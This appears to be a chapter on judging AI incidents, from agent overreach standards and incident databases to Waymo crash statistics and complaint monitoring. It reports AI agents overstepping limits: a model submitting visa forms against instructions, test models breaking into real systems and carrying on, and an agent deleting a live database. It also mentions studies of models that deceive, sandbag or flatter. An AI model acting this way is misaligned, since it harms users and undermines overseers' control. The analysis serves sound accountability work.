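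The judgement on authorisation would be more severe if the 20 applications came from a test in which the model had been told not to submit. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese news article that relays the Washington Post's reporting, describes a federal form that an agent submitted despite such an instruction. The comparison with a human might then be more lenient, since many people have clicked "continue" and found that they had submitted something. One such slip is easy to excuse, but 19 look much worse unless each was the first in a separate run. The transcripts should show whether the runs were separate.

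About a week after Anthropic's disclosure, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that contains another standard. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Hoefer thinks the visa case looks a lot like a control incident. That seems right if the submissions were "significant", which is largely for the reviewer to judge. But the guidance didn't exist when the model filed the forms, so it is fairer to apply it to later cases than to Anthropic's conduct in this one.

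### What inclusion in an incident database certifies

The rules for what to include in public databases of AI incidents are also standards. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares three definitions. One comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that also tracks incidents in the news. The others come from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies. Both accept reports from anyone.

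| Body | What counts as an incident | The visa case |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | The development or use of an AI system caused harm to people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights | Probably not, since nobody has shown any harm |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is implicated | Possibly, as a near harm |
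| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Arguable, since it became public but disrupted little |

The biggest difference is between "caused" and "alleged". The OECD's wording requires someone to establish that the AI system did the damage, while the AI Incident Database requires only a credible claim that a system was involved. The lower requirement suits a database meant to help people learn from failures early, because waiting for proof would leave out most cases for years. Events like the visa applications may fit better in the OECD's separate category of "hazards".

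An entry in the AI Incident Database shows that someone reported an event and an editor thought it met the definition of an incident, but not that the allegation is true, that the AI system was at fault or that anyone investigated. An event's absence from the database shows even less, because reporting is voluntary and few people do it. In May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the database's 657 incidents, many of them from American and British newspapers.

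Agarwal and Nene also found entries in AIAAIC that other bodies might reject. One concerned scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions. Agarwal and Nene argue that this was a failure of the papers' authors and the journals' checks, and that it doesn't meet the OECD's definition. Two other entries, about companies training models on other people's work, may or may not count as incidents, depending on the definition used. AIAAIC openly collects controversies as well as incidents, so these entries aren't necessarily mistakes, but anyone who counts its records as "AI harms" will overestimate the number of harms.

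### Why the Agent Incident Registry keeps four things apart

Definitions like these require a single yes-or-no decision about events that differ in several ways. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a catalogue that records these differences separately. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it.

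Two of their examples show why one label isn't enough. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. That record counts as realised harm because a real party suffered a consequence. The record of the Microsoft 365 Copilot weakness described earlier counts as demonstrated capability, because researchers found the weakness before anyone documented a victim and showed only that an attack could work.

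The registry also records who acted. The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records. In 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on a system's output, and in the other two someone merely elicited a response. Treating all 487 as agent actions would misclassify more than a fifth of them.

The type of disclosure describes how an event came to light, and it turns out to be closely related to whether harm occurred.

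| Type of disclosure | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure that no attacker triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported responsibly to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Across the whole catalogue, 38% of records involve realised harm. That share would fall if researchers published another hundred demonstrations, even if agents were no safer, so Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of risk. Most of their analysis covers a smaller set of 336 records in which a generative system (one that produces text, code or other content) acted as the agent. Of these, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%.

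The visa applications became public after the registry's closing date. Under the registry's rules, they would probably count as a safety failure in which the agent acted, with no realised harm. Both critics and defenders of Anthropic could accept that description, which is the main advantage of keeping the labels separate. The registry doesn't cover whether the conduct was acceptable, but it includes the findings reviewers need to apply most of the standards above. It doesn't record what the agent knew, which METR's scales require.

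The separate labels also help people who design tests. All 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark cover failures that an attacker triggers. None resembles the 92 safety failures in which nobody attacked the system, so an agent could pass every case and still delete a customer's database unprompted.

### Whether two reviewers would agree

A standard is of limited use if two careful people apply it to the same incident and reach different results. Having them label the same incidents independently would test this, as in the tests of automated judges. Kumar and colleagues instead had one curator make or settle the first labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels in view. People tend to accept an existing label, so an agreement figure would have overstated how well the two agreed. The researchers recognise this and don't publish one.

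They marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records, or 23%, which gives some idea of the difficulty. This has only a modest effect on their totals. Among all the records in which an agent acted, 33% involved realised harm, and that share could range from 27% to 42% depending on how they resolve the debatable ones. But for a company named in one of those 113 records, the disputed label may decide whether people blame its product or the person who used it.

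Agarwal and Nene warn that people classify incidents differently according to their experience and understanding, but they don't measure how often. *Toward a public science of model behavior* suggests why agreement may be hard to reach: a test of ability usually has a correct answer, but nobody has written down the correct response to every conversation with a vulnerable user. Even experts who had a reference answer agreed only moderately in Li and colleagues' study of code analyses. Reviewers would probably agree more about whether harm occurred than about whether an agent knew it was exceeding its task. Until someone publishes a measurement of how often reviewers disagree about incidents, a close case deserves a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the first.

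### Whether a model can intend anything

Several of these standards depend on a state of mind. METR's overreach scale covers what an agent did "knowingly", and the White House's word "fraudulent" implies intent to deceive. One objection is that a language model produces text and tool calls by calculation, so it makes no sense to ask what it meant to do, and reviewers should judge only the action and its effects.

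Reviewers can use "intend" and "know" to describe patterns in a model's behaviour without claiming that it has experiences or deserves blame. These patterns affect what a developer should do next. If the visa model mistook the live site for the practice copy, a clear banner on practice forms might fix the problem. If it recognised the live site and submitted the form anyway, the banner would not help, because the fault would lie in how the model treats limits.

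Transcripts sometimes contain good evidence of what a model did after realising it had entered a system outside its exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes one break-in in which an Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. The model stopped when it recognised that the account it had entered had "no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge". Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that older models carried on after such a realisation. It is reasonable to judge those models more severely, but a reviewer who looked only at each model's first break-in would miss the difference.

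*Why did my model do that* studies how to find a model's motives, with the aim of being able to "incriminate or exonerate" it. The researchers built situations in which models cheated, deceived people or deliberately underperformed without being prompted to, then investigated which of several plausible motives explained the behaviour. An investigator could similarly rerun the visa task 100 times with a notice that the site is live. If the model stopped in 95 runs, it probably hadn't realised the site was live in the original runs. If it submitted the form in 95, not knowing would be a poor excuse. Neither result would prove what happened in the original runs.

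A model's conduct can fall between intentional harm and innocent mistake. Anthropic also says its models showed "recklessness" in the break-ins. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a propensity to keep trying. The term fits a model that continues its task despite signs of possible harm, but doesn't aim to cause harm. Anthropic pairs it with "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. Reviewers can look for both in a transcript by listing the signs that a target was real and checking how the model responded to each.

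People sometimes give intention too much weight when they judge an incident. Anthropic thinks, from the Philadelphia transcript, that Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. The police objected that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a murder. Even if Anthropic is right about the motive, the police would still have a valid complaint, because a detective who received the tip would have wasted just as much time on it.

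### Model, developer or deployer

Reviewers may agree that something went wrong but disagree about whose failure it was. The Next Web describes Anthropic's break-ins as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent failures by models. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, had left the models with internet access. On this account, a verdict against Claude distracts from the people who set up the test.

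Much evidence supports that view. Anthropic writes that cybersecurity tests create "selection pressure" towards persistence and working around obstacles. It also says that many of the cases in its October report began with unclear or impossible tasks, and it is repairing or removing training environments that encouraged Claude to get around restrictions. A company that trains a model to find a way past obstacles, then gives it a practice form that doesn't load, is partly responsible for where the form ends up. TRT Haber's *Bir yapay zeka daha başka firmaların sistemlerine sızdı* reports that Anthropic accepted full responsibility for the three break-ins it disclosed in July.

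The argument for judging the model as well as the company is practical. If Anthropic had only disconnected its tests from the internet, the same tendency would have remained in a product that customers connect to the internet every day. A developer can use a verdict on the model to decide what to retrain or restrict. That verdict can't serve as a punishment, and it shouldn't replace a verdict on the company.

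A reviewer can judge each party separately by asking what it controlled and what it could have foreseen. In the visa case, Anthropic trained the model, wrote the task and ran the test, so there was no separate deployer to share the blame. The State Department offered a public form and had no reason to expect practice runs. The division of responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular is less clear for the break-ins. The Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

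In the deletion case, the company that deployed the agent put a shortcut to its accounts in a folder that it told the agent to clear, and it could have tested the task on a copy first. The developer sold an agent that follows shortcuts without checking where they lead, and it could foresee that risk more easily than an office manager could. Most of the responsibility would shift to the company if it had turned off a confirmation step that the developer recommended, and back to the developer if the developer had already heard the same complaint from other customers and told nobody.

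## Judging a pattern across many reports

If ten customers complain that an agent deleted files it shouldn't have touched, the agent may have a serious fault, or the developer may just have many customers. To tell which, the developer needs to know how much people used the agent.

Suppose two fleets of driverless cars operate for a year. Fleet A has 12 crashes and fleet B has 20, but fleet A's crash rate per mile is no lower than fleet B's.

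| | Crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 12 | 3 million | 4 | 2.1 to 7.0 |
| Fleet B | 20 | 10 million | 2 | 1.2 to 3.1 |

B's rate is half of A's, but the intervals, which give the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each count, overlap. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether the true rates differ, so it helps to test the difference directly. Fleet A drove 3 million of the 13 million miles. If both fleets had the same true rate, A would have 12 or more of the 32 crashes about 5% of the time. This suggests a real difference but isn't conclusive. With ten times the miles and ten times the crashes, the intervals would shrink to 3.3 to 4.8 for A and 1.7 to 2.3 for B, and few people would doubt the difference.

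Miles are a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which events could have occurred. Other products need other measures, and the choice can make the same error look much more or less serious. The 12 invoices were 3% of the files the agent deleted that night. If the company has run the agent 5,000 times with no other error, that night was also one bad session in 5,000. An insurer that covers a year of use would want the second figure, while a manager deciding whether the agent may delete files without confirmation would want something closer to the first.

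A reviewer also needs a comparator, such as human drivers or an earlier version of the system, against which to judge the system's record. Even a well-measured gap between the records of fleets A and B wouldn't show which drives better if A works in a crowded city centre and B on quiet suburban roads.

### What the driving data can support

Driverless cars make a good test case because companies have to report their crashes and at least one publishes its mileage. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of driving record in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* and argue that people often draw conclusions from them that the records can't support.

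| Record | What it measures | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports | How often automation gave way to a human driver during tests, and the test mileage | What one company's testing in California involved | One company's cars are safer than another's |
| Federal crash reports | Crashes that companies must report | A certain kind of crash is happening and needs investigation | One company's cars crash more often than another's, or than people do |
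| Exposure-adjusted studies | Crashes per mile, set against a human benchmark | These cars crash less often than people on similar roads in the same cities | They would also do so in snow |

A disengagement happens when a test car's automation switches off or its safety driver takes over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles presents its disengagement reports as records of each company's activity, not as a ranking. Companies choose their own routes and vehicles, so a company could report fewer disengagements by testing on empty roads. It could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before intervening, which might make the tests more dangerous. The older reports left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. California has since changed its rules, which makes comparisons between years harder.

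The federal record comes from the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has required crash reports since 2021. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, show how far its raw numbers are from a count of serious crashes. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, and they examined reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024:

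- 1,692 records covered only 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and because two firms sometimes had to report the same crash.
- Of the 977, the researchers excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened under manual driving or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. Two more had incomplete descriptions.
- Of the remaining 736, they judged that an ordinary driver might have reported only 22% to the police.

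Claims Journal (2026) breaks down that 22% by company: 89 crashes involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, ten Zoox and ten other companies. Ranking the companies by these counts would repeat the mistake about fleet A. Outsiders can't correct the ranking for mileage, because no national rule requires the companies to report it and only Waymo published enough for the researchers to calculate a rate.

The reporting threshold has also changed. The order at first covered any physical contact, but since June 2025 it has used thresholds closer to those for police reports. The number of reports could therefore fall without any change in how the cars drive.

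Dividing crashes by miles driven doesn't help if the two come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) took driverless-car incidents from several jurisdictions, recorded in the AI Incident Database, and divided them by 23.4 million autonomous miles driven only in California. The resulting rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles looks slightly better than a national human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes, but the database also includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report. The paper urges caution about the comparison. The slight upward trend in raw counts and downward trend in the rate were both well within what chance could produce.

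### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in cars with no driver. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes that involved | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
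| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier Waymo study that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over about 7 million miles. The estimate has hardly changed since then, although the mileage has grown 38-fold.

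Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and miles driven on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, in the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They give more weight to the districts where the cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. They count all of Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, because the benchmark also includes crashes regardless of fault.

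Human crash rates used for comparison with a driverless fleet also have to be based on crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022, the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look about 30% worse than human drivers if compared with the crash rate, but 24% better if compared with the crashed-vehicle rate.

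The correction for unreported crashes is probably the most doubtful of these steps, since it is a national estimate and reporting habits differ between cities. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks are not corrected this way, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

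The serious-injury result depends on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages work out to about three, where the benchmark predicts 58. An underlying rate that would normally produce nearly nine could produce three by chance, but even nine would be about 85% fewer than predicted. Waymo relies on police reports for this category and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the count could rise a little.

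The percentages also depend on how often human drivers have injury crashes in each city. Waymo's injury rate is lower in Phoenix (0.56) than in San Francisco (0.67). Yet its percentage reduction is smaller in Phoenix, 71% against 90%, because human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile.

#### Which crashes remain

At the average human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 169 expected and 88 recorded. Teoh and his colleagues suggest a reason. In their data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often.

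*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types because mileage data are missing. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share of the total also falls, and researchers can measure that share for every company that files reports. But shares alone can mislead. For example, front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of injury crashes in the human benchmark and about 48% of Waymo's. Someone who saw only those shares might conclude that Waymo had a growing problem with front-to-rear crashes, even though their number had roughly halved.

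#### The independent check

Waymo publishes its crash identifiers and mileage so that others can repeat its calculations, and its methods come from peer-reviewed papers that its own researchers co-wrote. In the IIHS study, by contrast, the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a famous name. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the crashes on which they did not.

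Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Because the result is based on only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own estimate.

The results vary by city. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but the sample was small. Waymo's figure of a 90% reduction for San Francisco is compatible with the 35% because it covers only injuries and includes 18 more months. But a reader who saw only the 90% figure would get a more favorable impression of Waymo's safety there.

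The study is a preprint that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, and it is only partly independent. The companies supplied the crash descriptions, and Waymo supplied the driverless mileage. Two of the three researchers had also worked with Waymo staff to write the RAVE checklist, a set of recommendations for studies of this kind. None of that makes the finding wrong, but an error in Waymo's mileage would affect both comparisons.

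### Choosing the comparator

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several objections to Waymo's figures. Some critics think it is unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with all human traffic, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of two groups of human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with people driving the latest generation of vehicles, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer cars explain little of the gap. However, the insurer Swiss Re did the study together with Waymo,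 and the group driving newer cars still included drunk and tired drivers.

A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Waymo uses an attentive driver as a benchmark in other research on avoiding collisions. It defends using the average driver for crash rates because it wants to know how its service changes the present level of harm. The average driver is a sensible benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but is less useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful professional driver. Waymo says that no public data on taxis or ride-hailing would support a comparison with professional drivers.

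Phil Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. An average can indeed hide a bad new software release. If a release tripled Waymo's injury rate for 10 million miles, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.72. Single events therefore still need attention. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone.

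The gap between 271 million miles and the trillions that Americans drive each year is a weaker objection to the comparison, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. In an example from Waymo, the uncertainty intervals barely change once the human group has more than 100 million miles.

Before each software release, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough by making an argument called a safety case, and it later checks that decision against the crash record. It doesn't treat its comparison with human drivers as proof that the cars are safe enough. In Scriven's terms, the comparison ranks the cars above human drivers, while "safe enough" is a grade and needs its own standard.

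### The evaluation contract

Lin and her colleagues generalise from driving to any AI system in use. They propose that an evaluator write an "evaluation contract", a statement of what must be true for a set of records to support a particular claim. The contract addresses five mismatches.

| Mismatch | How it arises in driving | What the contract must state |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Someone treats few disengagements as proof of safe driving | The ability in question, and why the measured event represents it |
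| Exposure | Someone compares crash counts without miles | The opportunities over which events could occur |
| Domain | Someone applies results from dry, mapped streets to snow | The conditions and users that the claim covers |
| Capture | One company detects and reports light contacts that another misses | How events enter the record and who classifies them |
| Governance | The operator holds the data and picks the comparator | Who has access, who chose the comparison and how independent they are |

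The evaluator chooses the claim before looking for data, though people usually start with the data they have. Suppose the developer of the deletion agent wants to claim that its new version is less likely than the old one to delete the wrong files. It first has to define "wrong", perhaps as any deletion outside the folder named in the instructions. It could then measure errors per 1,000 deletions. If it only has data from shared office drives, it could limit the claim to those. If the new version also keeps better logs, it will seem to make more errors, so both versions need the same logging. Someone outside the product team might choose which customers to include.

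None of this is possible if the old version never logged which folder its instructions named, so Lin and colleagues want developers to plan the evaluation before deployment.

Lin and colleagues propose the contract only as a concept. They offer no new metric, haven't tried the contract on a real evaluation, and leave open how well it would transfer beyond driving. They also don't specify how close a match has to be, and no two sets of records match perfectly. The contract would be more useful if evaluators also asked which way each mismatch shifts the result and by how much. For example, the missing correction in Waymo's airbag figures probably makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is, so this is no reason to reject the claim that the cars do better.

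#### Access and independence

Like OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, Waymo holds the evidence and has an interest in the answer. It can compare crash rates because it knows its mileage, but it also chooses the benchmark. An outsider with only the public crash reports can't calculate a rate.

Lin and colleagues want to keep operators involved, because many evaluations would be impossible without them. They suggest that operators publish their definitions and methods, and that outsiders audit the data or repeat the analysis under controlled access. Waymo already publishes many of its definitions and methods. A legal duty to report mileage would go further, because researchers could then include companies that are unwilling to be compared.

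The IIHS researchers also doubt that their method can last. Three people can read 977 crash descriptions, but there are more to read with every new city. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system, though it is satisfied that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### How much driving rare harms require

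Deaths are what people fear most from driverless cars, and they are the hardest outcome to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show that it is no more deadly than people. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had exactly that rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be

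(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ

At the human death rate, a fleet would have about a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If a fleet does so, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The rule of three is based on the same reasoning.

A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to almost 580 million. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short even with no deaths, and its published category combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo could have a far lower death rate than human drivers and still not have driven enough miles to prove it.

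The calculation also assumes that the fleet stays the same throughout. If a company replaces its software halfway, the earlier miles are evidence only about the old software. Strictly, the calculation would have to start again with each release, which no company could realistically do. Instead, people assume that a new version is at least as good as the last, and pre-release tests have to justify that assumption.

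Researchers can reach a conclusion sooner by studying events that are more common than deaths, such as injuries or airbag deployments. This works if whatever prevents ordinary crashes also prevents fatal ones. It probably does for the most part, but a car might avoid nearly all everyday collisions and still have a rare fault that kills someone. Researchers wouldn't see that fault in the injury figures, which is another example of the construct mismatch.

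Software agents accumulate use faster than driverless cars, and a popular product might run 300 million sessions in a few weeks. But a car's sensors usually detect a collision, whereas an agent may delete an invoice that nobody misses for ten months. A long run of sessions without complaints is therefore reassuring only if someone would have noticed the harm.

### Reports without a denominator

Exposure is often unknown. For example, a regulator may receive hundreds of reports about a medicine without knowing how many people took it. Drug safety specialists then use the proportional reporting ratio to check whether a particular reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about that medicine than of the reports about other medicines.

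Suppose a database holds 200 reports about a new drug, and 40 of them mention liver damage. It also holds 2,000 reports about other drugs, and 100 of them mention liver damage.

(40 / 200) / (100 / 2,000) = 20% / 5% = 4

Liver damage is four times as prominent in reports about the new drug as in reports about other drugs. The 95% interval runs from about 2.9 to 5.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the ratio doesn't show that people who take the drug are four times as likely to suffer liver damage, or even that the drug causes it. Doctors may have read a news story about the drug and started to report every case. They may also prescribe the drug mainly to patients who already have liver disease.

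The ratio for liver damage can change even when the number of people with liver damage doesn't. Of the 200 reports, 160 concern other reactions, such as headaches. If a new coating on the pill prevents most headaches and those 160 reports fall to 40, liver damage will make up 40 of 80 reports, and its ratio will rise from 4 to 10. Conversely, a drug that causes every reaction at ten times the usual rate has a ratio of 1 for all of them.

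For these reasons, a high ratio is a signal to investigate. Using it to judge AI products would raise the same problems. A large share of the complaints about a chatbot might concern bad medical advice because the advice is dangerous, because many ill people use the chatbot, or because it has few other faults. The US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events with medical devices, including those that use AI, likewise contains reports of problems but not the number of times that hospitals used each device without one.

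### Aggregated individual reporting

Most companies that take complaints deal with them one at a time. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that someone also collect them in order to judge the system as a whole. Their scheme has three parts:

1. People who use a particular system, or whom it affects, report experiences that they think were harmful.
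2. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns.
3. If a pattern meets a condition, the administrator acts on it.

The public databases of AI incidents don't meet this description, because they collect news about many systems. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public scheme of this kind for AI is in mainstream use. Their main precedent is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which two US health agencies run and monitor for side effects that are reported unusually often.

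Dai and colleagues contrast it with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the combined complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted. A customer may therefore get a reply while the practice that harmed her continues.

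The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the product or an outsider. A developer can withdraw a faulty version at once, but can also ignore the results or keep them private. A hospital that collects doctors' reports about an AI note-taking tool can't repair the tool, but it can warn staff and pressure the supplier. An outside charity or regulator may have to rely on publicity or the courts, and charities often run out of money.

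Social media users sometimes expose a pattern informally. In April 2025, they posted so many examples of GPT-4o's flattery that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to encourage, but OpenAI made no comparable public response. Dai and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the second problem was harder to fix. They also speculate that thousands of short, funny screenshots on Twitter made a pattern easier to see than Reddit's long personal stories did. A company that relies on social media is more likely to hear about faults that make entertaining posts than about other faults.

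#### A test that runs as reports arrive

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical method for the second step. The method identifies groups of people who make up a much larger share of the reports than of the users.

Suppose the developer of the deletion agent has many customers, and 10% of them keep shortcuts on their shared drives. Customers report lost files one by one. The developer wants to know whether customers with shortcuts account for more than 20% of reports, twice their expected share. If it ran an ordinary statistical test after every report, it would eventually get a false alarm, because each test is another chance to be wrong. It would also have to test many other groups, such as customers in each industry or country.

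One version of the method treats the problem as a series of bets. The developer starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the group's share is above 20%. In a simplified form, the money grows by a factor of 1.8 each time a report comes from a customer with shortcuts and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each time it doesn't. If the true share is exactly 20%, the bet is fair:

0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

A person who makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning £1 into £290. If the developer follows 29 groups and raises an alarm only when a group's pot reaches £290, the chance of any false alarm is at most 29/290, or 10%, however long the monitoring runs. If 40% of reports actually come from customers with shortcuts, ten typical reports multiply the pot by about 2.75, and the alarm sounds after roughly 56 reports. The published method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come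 in.

An alarm shows that a group is overrepresented among the reports. To say anything about harm, the developer needs a further assumption:

overrepresentation = relative risk × relative readiness to report

Customers with shortcuts make up four times as large a share of reports as of users. If they are as likely as other customers to report a loss, they suffer losses at four times the average rate. If they are twice as likely to report one, the rate is double the average, and if they are four times as likely, they are at no extra risk. The reports can't show which is true, so the developer would have to phone a random sample of customers and ask about losses.

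#### Results on vaccines and mortgages

The researchers tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and processed the reports in the order they arrived. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Both groups are now known to have a raised risk. Another version of the test flagged the young men after 34 reports, but its guarantee against false alarms is only approximate.

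The researchers ran this test in hindsight, so they already knew to look for myocarditis as a side effect, though they argue that doctors' case studies would have pointed to it in early 2021. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated, by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

In their second, harder example, they took 2019 mortgage data from three large American lenders and looked for groups whose members were often refused loans despite healthy finances. No reporting scheme existed, so they simulated one in which rejected applicants complained. In one version, people with healthy finances complained most often. In another, people with the weakest finances did, so most complaints were about refusals the lender could easily defend.

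| Who complained most | Reports before the first alarm | Flagged group's true risk, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 times |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 1.65 times |
| Applicants in the worst financial position | 403 | 1.65 times |

These are averages for the betting test, set to flag any group with more than 1.2 times its expected share. The misleading complaints made the test flag groups sooner, but those groups were still worse off than average. The faster, approximate test was less reliable. At a stricter setting, with the misleading complaints, the groups it flagged first had only 1.05 times the average risk, so a bank accused on that basis would have good reason to object.

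#### Silence and campaigns

The equation for overrepresentation also shows how the method can miss harm. If a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but is half as likely to report it, its share of the reports looks normal. People who don't speak the language of the complaint form, or who don't know that an AI system made the decision, may well report less often. The method also can't detect harm that falls on everyone equally, because it only compares groups within one system.

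Coordinated reports create the opposite problem. In the simplified version of the bet, ten reports in a row from customers with shortcuts would turn £1 into £357 and set off the alarm. If the reports were independent, this would be excellent evidence, because with a true share of 20%, it would happen by chance in only about one in ten million sets of ten. But a rival firm or an angry online forum could produce ten reports in an afternoon. Dai and colleagues raise this concern, citing review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with bad ratings.

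An administrator can limit the damage by accepting one report per account, asking for the transcript and checking a random subset of reports. Each precaution also makes reporting more trouble for honest people, and such schemes commonly suffer from low participation already. It may be better to keep the form short and check reports after an alarm. In the deletion case, the developer could ask the customers behind the last 50 reports for their logs and find out in a day or two whether the agent had followed shortcuts on their drives.

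## What reporting laws require and where they stop

Under the main AI laws, the company in the deletion case wouldn't have to report its 12 lost invoices to any authority. Nobody was injured, an office agent probably isn't a high-risk system under EU law, and the company doesn't develop frontier models, the most advanced kind. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in these laws and finds that recent legislation leaves the general term "incident" undefined and lists narrower, mostly very serious events.

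| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The national market surveillance authority | The provider investigates and takes corrective action |
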